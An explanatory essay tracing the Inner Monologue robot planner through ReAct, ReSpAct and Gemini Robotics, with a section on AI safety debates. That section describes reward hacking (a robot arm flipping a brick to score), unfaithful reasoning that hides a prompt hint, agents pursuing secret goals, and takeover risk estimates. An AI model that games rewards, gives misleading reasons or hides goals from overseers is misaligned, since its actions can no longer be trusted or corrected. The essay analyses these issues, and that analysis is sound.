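On the web page for their conference submission, Huang and colleagues list interrupting the robot, giving it a different task and sending it back to an earlier one, and write that "none of these behaviors are shown in the few-shot prompt". But two of the 11 examples in the prompt printed in their appendix show a person changing a request. In one, the robot has just picked up a lime soda to throw it away when the person says "I changed my mind" and asks to keep it, so the planner has the robot put it down. In the other, a person who has just received an apple decides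 against fruit, and the robot fetches chips instead. The person in the demonstration also says "I changed my mind". If this was the prompt behind the demonstration, as the matching format suggests, it contained close precedents for the first switch, but none for returning to an abandoned task or for an outright order to stop.

The claim is better supported on the simulated tabletop, where nobody interrupts the robot in the printed examples. In one transcript, a person switches to Chinese halfway through a task and asks the robot to put the blue block in the blue bowl. The planner rewrites the goal in English and continues. It also handles a new instruction full of typing errors and one that arrives at an unusual point in the sequence.

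Other demonstrations are less impressive on a close reading. In one, the robot is asked to put any two blocks in a purple bowl but fails to lift a purple block that the team had made too heavy. The planner then receives feedback that the block is too heavy, along with a request for a new plan. It answers that it needs a lighter block and picks the blue one, although nothing in its prompt indicates what any block weighs. Huang and colleagues present this as the planner proposing its own goal, but the original goal of putting two blocks in the bowl stays the same.

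Afterwards, a person asks what is in the purple bowl and where the purple block is. The planner correctly answers that the bowl holds the red and blue blocks and that the purple block is on the table. It has no camera image, so its answers depend on the written record of which moves succeeded and which one failed. An error in that record could therefore lead to a wrong answer, even with the blocks in plain view.

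## From a robot planner to the debate on language-model agents

Within three months, researchers had applied the same kind of loop to tasks without a robot. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model search Wikipedia, shop on a simulated website and play a text game about household chores. The team, from Princeton and Google, used the same 540-billion-parameter PaLM as the kitchen experiment. They call Inner Monologue "perhaps the closest prior work", credit it as the first closed-loop system of this kind, and write that ReAct builds on it.

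"ReAct" objects to the word "monologue". It argues that the text in Inner Monologue covers only the state of the surroundings and what the robot still has to do. Someone thinking through a job would also reason about how to do it.

ReAct makes room for that reasoning by widening the choice of actions. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*, the record of everything it has observed and done so far, and picks an action from a set *A*. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set to

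**A ∪ L**

where *L* is the set of everything one can write in language. When the model picks something from *L*, which they call a thought, nothing happens in the world and no observation comes back. The thought simply joins the context, so it affects later choices. In the household game, a thought might be that a desk lamp is probably on a desk, a shelf or a dresser. No success detector or object list would supply that sentence.

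The criticism fits the kitchen version well, since the feedback there came from classifiers and people. It is less fair to the simulated tabletop version, where the planner wrote "Robot thought" lines. Yao and colleagues describe these lines as restating spatial facts, but the planner also used them to break the instruction into sub-goals.

### A test against an imitation

The game, ALFWorld, describes a simulated house in text and accepts typed commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". A task can involve more than 50 locations. Yao and colleagues tested the model on 134 unseen games, with two worked examples in each prompt, and repeated the test with six prompts for each type of task.

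With the best of its six prompts, ReAct won 71% of the games. A version with the thoughts removed won 45%, and a version written to imitate Inner Monologue won 53%. Choosing the best of six results raises any method's score, and here it raised ReAct's more than the imitation's. Averaged over all the prompts, ReAct won 57% and the imitation 48%, a gap of 9 points instead of 18. The imitation also did better than ReAct on one of the six types of task, cleaning an object and putting it away.

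Yao and colleagues built the imitation by rewriting the thoughts in the same worked solutions. The new thoughts were limited to breaking down the current goal and naming the current sub-goal. They left out reasoning about when a sub-goal was complete and which one came next, as well as general knowledge about where things are in a house. The team found that the imitation often misjudged whether a sub-goal was finished.

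In the original system, success and scene feedback helped the planner with that. The imitation had the game's ordinary replies, such as "Nothing happens", but no separate check for success, no value functions and no person to answer questions. The test is decent evidence that free-form thoughts help a model play ALFWorld, but weak evidence about how Inner Monologue itself would have done.

Tests on Wikipedia questions showed more clearly what feedback and reasoning each contribute. The researchers read 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from a model that reasoned without looking anything up. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the second model's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which it kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

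Dongre, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ReSpAct*, let the model talk to a user as well as think and act. In ALFWorld, with GPT-4o and the best of six prompts, their system won 87.3% of games, while a variant in the style of Inner Monologue won 48.5%. They think the variant scored low because it asked too many questions and failed to notice when a task was finished.

The "user" was a program that had the correct plan for each game, but it was not always helpful. In one failed run, the model says it has put a salt shaker in a cabinet, the simulated user sends it to a different cabinet, and the two then discuss at length why the shaker won't go in. ReSpAct's results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. It averaged 85.3% with a knowledgeable user, 52.9% with one who gave vague or incomplete answers, and 32.1% with one who gave random information. Inner Monologue's human feedback came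 from people who were trying to help.

### Do the thoughts do the work?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that reasoning explained ReAct's results at all. They changed the worked examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts one feature at a time and ran the game with four newer models.

| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
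|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with irrelevant filler | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Both examples from a different type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

In the last row, where neither example matched the task, every model's performance collapsed, even though the types of task share most of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to put one object somewhere and it had to do the same with two. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the most similar example.

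This can't explain ReAct's lead over the imitation of Inner Monologue, because both used the same worked solutions. The filler result is more relevant, since three of the four models did about as well or better without meaningful thoughts, though Claude Opus lost nearly half its successes. The scores also seem to depend heavily on the set-up and the model. GPT-4 won 23% of games with the original ReAct prompts here, while Dongre and colleagues report about 80% for ReAct with GPT-4o.

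Verma and colleagues show how much an agent's apparent ability can depend on how closely its tasks resemble the worked examples in its prompt. This matters for Inner Monologue mainly because several of its tests closely resembled the examples in its prompts.

### Scaling up SayCan and telling it to be good

By then, people concerned with AI safety had been arguing for two years about language models that direct robots, mostly about SayCan. *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics* (2022), a forum post from that August, repeated the SayCan team's remark that, for the first time, a better language model had brought a similar improvement in a robot. If that continued, a much better model might make a very capable robot, and contributors to online forums asked whether such a system would be safe.

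One writer argued that a language-model agent could be aligned, meaning that it would act in line with human intentions and values, if someone simply told it to be. A language model asked for a poem about pirates writes about pirates. By the same logic, the most likely continuation of a request for an aligned plan is an aligned plan, and a robot that only follows the model's plans would be aligned too. The writer asked GPT-3 for a plan to make as many pencils as possible in line with human values. The reply was a sentence about sustainable materials, efficient manufacturing and ethical distribution. The writer admitted that this was too vague to use, but took it as a sign that the model had some grasp of what people care about.

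The writer also thought SayCan avoided some familiar dangers because it involved no reinforcement learning and had no utility function, a numerical score of outcomes for a system to maximise. SayCan's value functions did in fact come from reinforcement learning, but this mistake barely weakens the main argument.

In reply, some critics objected to the word "likeliest", because a language model is trained to predict text, and the most probable text after "here is a perfectly aligned plan" need not be an aligned plan. Others pointed out that a model trained only to predict might still develop its own goals, and that nobody had the tools to inspect a model and rule this out.

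In a similar exchange, another writer proposed connecting SayCan's choice of actions to the language model's knowledge of ethics. If a person shouted "STOP", the system would consult that knowledge, conclude that people want it to stop, and stop. The writer asked opponents where this would fail. One answered that they had always expected language models to give acceptable answers to simple ethical questions, and that this had never been the hard part of alignment. A system can know what people want without acting on it. Another cited Delphi, a model built to answer moral questions, which had rated killing someone as worse than letting someone die, and also the reverse. The proposer replied that inconsistency made Delphi a bad AI, but not a murderous one.

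The sceptics had the stronger argument, and Inner Monologue provides some evidence for it that doesn't depend on speculation about future models. An instruction to be good would enter the planner's prompt as text, just as a failure note does. Huang and colleagues' planner sometimes failed to act on failure notes, and it could fail to act on such an instruction in the same way, although it did respond to "please stop" in one demonstration.

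### The cat in the dishwasher

In August 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more practical case against the PaLM version of SayCan in *What's wrong with Google's new robot*. He found the demonstration impressive but doubted that anyone should build on it.

Marcus's central question was what checks whether the robot should do something, since the value functions check only whether it can. Putting the cat in the dishwasher, for example, might be feasible. A robot could also do this by mistake if someone says "put it in the dishwasher" and the language model takes "it" to mean the cat. Misreading a request is more dangerous for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot can break things or hurt someone rather than just produce a bad sentence.

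He had several further objections:

- Engineers routinely use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for microprocessors and large aircraft. Marcus saw no obvious way to apply it to a system built on a large language model.
- Rare situations had held back driverless cars for years, and homes are full of them. More data may not help, because a household robot can't learn by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable even once.
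- SayCan succeeded about 75% of the time at best, with only six verbs to deal with. A robot that lifted a grandfather into bed three times out of four would be useless.

The point about feasibility correctly describes SayCan. But having only six verbs also limits the harm a robot can do, because a robot that can only choose from a short list of skills can't do most of the harmful things one might imagine. That protection shrinks as the list grows, and a useful home robot needs a long list.

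Inner Monologue is more reliable than SayCan but doesn't answer the question about the cat. If the robot failed at a harmful skill, success feedback would only prompt the planner to try it again. Huang and colleagues mention feedback modules for safety and ethics, but only as future work.

### Plans that people can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents could make a catastrophe much less likely. They define a language agent as a program that keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file and repeatedly calls a language model to update them and decide what to do. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants plan their days this way. They mention PaLM-E, a later Google model, when discussing robots, but cite neither SayCan nor Inner Monologue.

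They claim three advantages. First, designers can state a goal in words instead of turning it into a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack red bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent told to stack the bricks would know that flipping one doesn't count. Second, language agents can distinguish a goal from the means of reaching it. An agent that other researchers had trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need. Third, people can read a language agent's plans and stop it if they find something alarming.

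To put numbers on this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Given human-level AI, these are the chances that aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use, that some misaligned systems then seek power in damaging ways, that this ends in humanity losing control, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, they give

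**0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10**

If language agents cut the first and third by a factor of ten and the second by half, the result is

**0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005**

With smaller cuts, of a half and a quarter, it is 1.9%. The reduction therefore ranges from fivefold to two-hundredfold, depending on how one reads "very substantially", their phrase for the larger cuts. The calculation illustrates their view but adds no evidence for it.

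Their strongest evidence would be a demonstration that the sentences control the behaviour. Yao and colleagues offer a small example from an ALFWorld game that ReAct was losing. A person deleted one false sentence from its thoughts and added some hints to another, and the model then won.

The best reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini is that a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. They discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which a hint in the prompt swayed a model's answer, and the model then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not much worried, because nobody would give an agent such a prompt and because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The later results of Verma and colleagues are harder to dismiss. If a model performs as well with filler as with relevant thoughts, its thoughts reveal little about why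 it acts. With GPT-3.5 Instruct, 40% of thoughts led directly to an invalid action.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought a language model with secret goals would struggle to pursue them, because nobody tells the model that its answers steer an agent, and any long-term scheme would have to sit in a memory file that people can read. The first reason was already weak, because Inner Monologue's kitchen prompt opens with a greeting from a robot. Google now also trains models specifically to direct robots.

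Inner Monologue is only partly readable. Anyone can read the text that reaches the planner, but the kitchen planner outputs only the name of the next skill. A person can therefore see its input and the skill it selected, but not why it selected that skill.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's current robots still separate planning from movement. The planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), which Google announced on 30 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes it as a high-level brain that talks with people, plans tasks of many steps, tracks whether each has succeeded and recognises when to try again. It leaves movement to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. The company's newest model of that kind, Gemini Robotics 2.5, can control anything from a pair of arms to a full humanoid,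 according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

| Job | Inner Monologue's kitchen robot, 2022 | Google DeepMind's robots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | PaLM, with value functions | ER 2 |
| Judging success | Two purpose-built classifiers | ER 2 |
| Identifying objects | A person typing a list | ER 2 |
| Talking with people | PaLM, with a separate prompt | ER 2 |
| Moving | Separate skills, learned or scripted | Gemini Robotics 2.5 or a similar model |

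One model now does most of what Huang and colleagues needed several components and a human helper to do. It also works from images and video, so feedback no longer has to be converted to text before the planner can use it. It can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, whereas the 2022 planner waited for each skill to end.

Fei Xia, a lead author of Inner Monologue, also co-wrote Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, which introduced an earlier version of the planner to developers in September 2025. In its example task, a robot has to look up the local rules online to sort rubbish into compost, recycling and general waste. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports a demonstration in which the 2026 version, ER 2, directed a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to fetch a snack, much like the errands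 in Inner Monologue's 2022 tests.

The roles of planner and mover have become slightly less separate. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the previous generation's movement model also reasons before it acts and can split a long task into shorter segments.

Google DeepMind has also begun to test for the kind of check that Marcus found missing. Its ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark (Google DeepMind, 2026) measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

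Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, tested planners separately from skilled movement. Language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner around an office on tasks involved in delivering butter, such as finding the right package and waiting for the person to confirm they had taken it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. Models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and with social understanding. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, despite its special training, did no better than general-purpose models. All of those models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what ER 2 can do.
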